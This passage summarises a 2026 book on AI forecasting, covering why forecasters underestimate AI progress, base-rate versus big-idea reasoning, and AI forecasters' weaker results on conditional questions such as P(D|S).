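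In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander writes that specialized AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that AI progress is still an "anomaly" that humans and machines both underestimate. One of the failures he lists is their forecast in the summer of 2026, which gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year.

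Alexander describes two possible explanations. Forecasters may have made a single large mistake about the speed of AI, which has affected all their answers since 2022 and may not continue. Or the usual way to forecast well, which is to start from a base rate and adjust it slightly, may work badly for AI, and reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models, may have worked better. A few years of related surprises aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but if the second is, estimates of P(S) that start from base rates will tend to be too low.

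Forecasters can't just hand the question to an AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. P(D|S) is the answer to such a question, and nobody can score an estimate of it until S happens.
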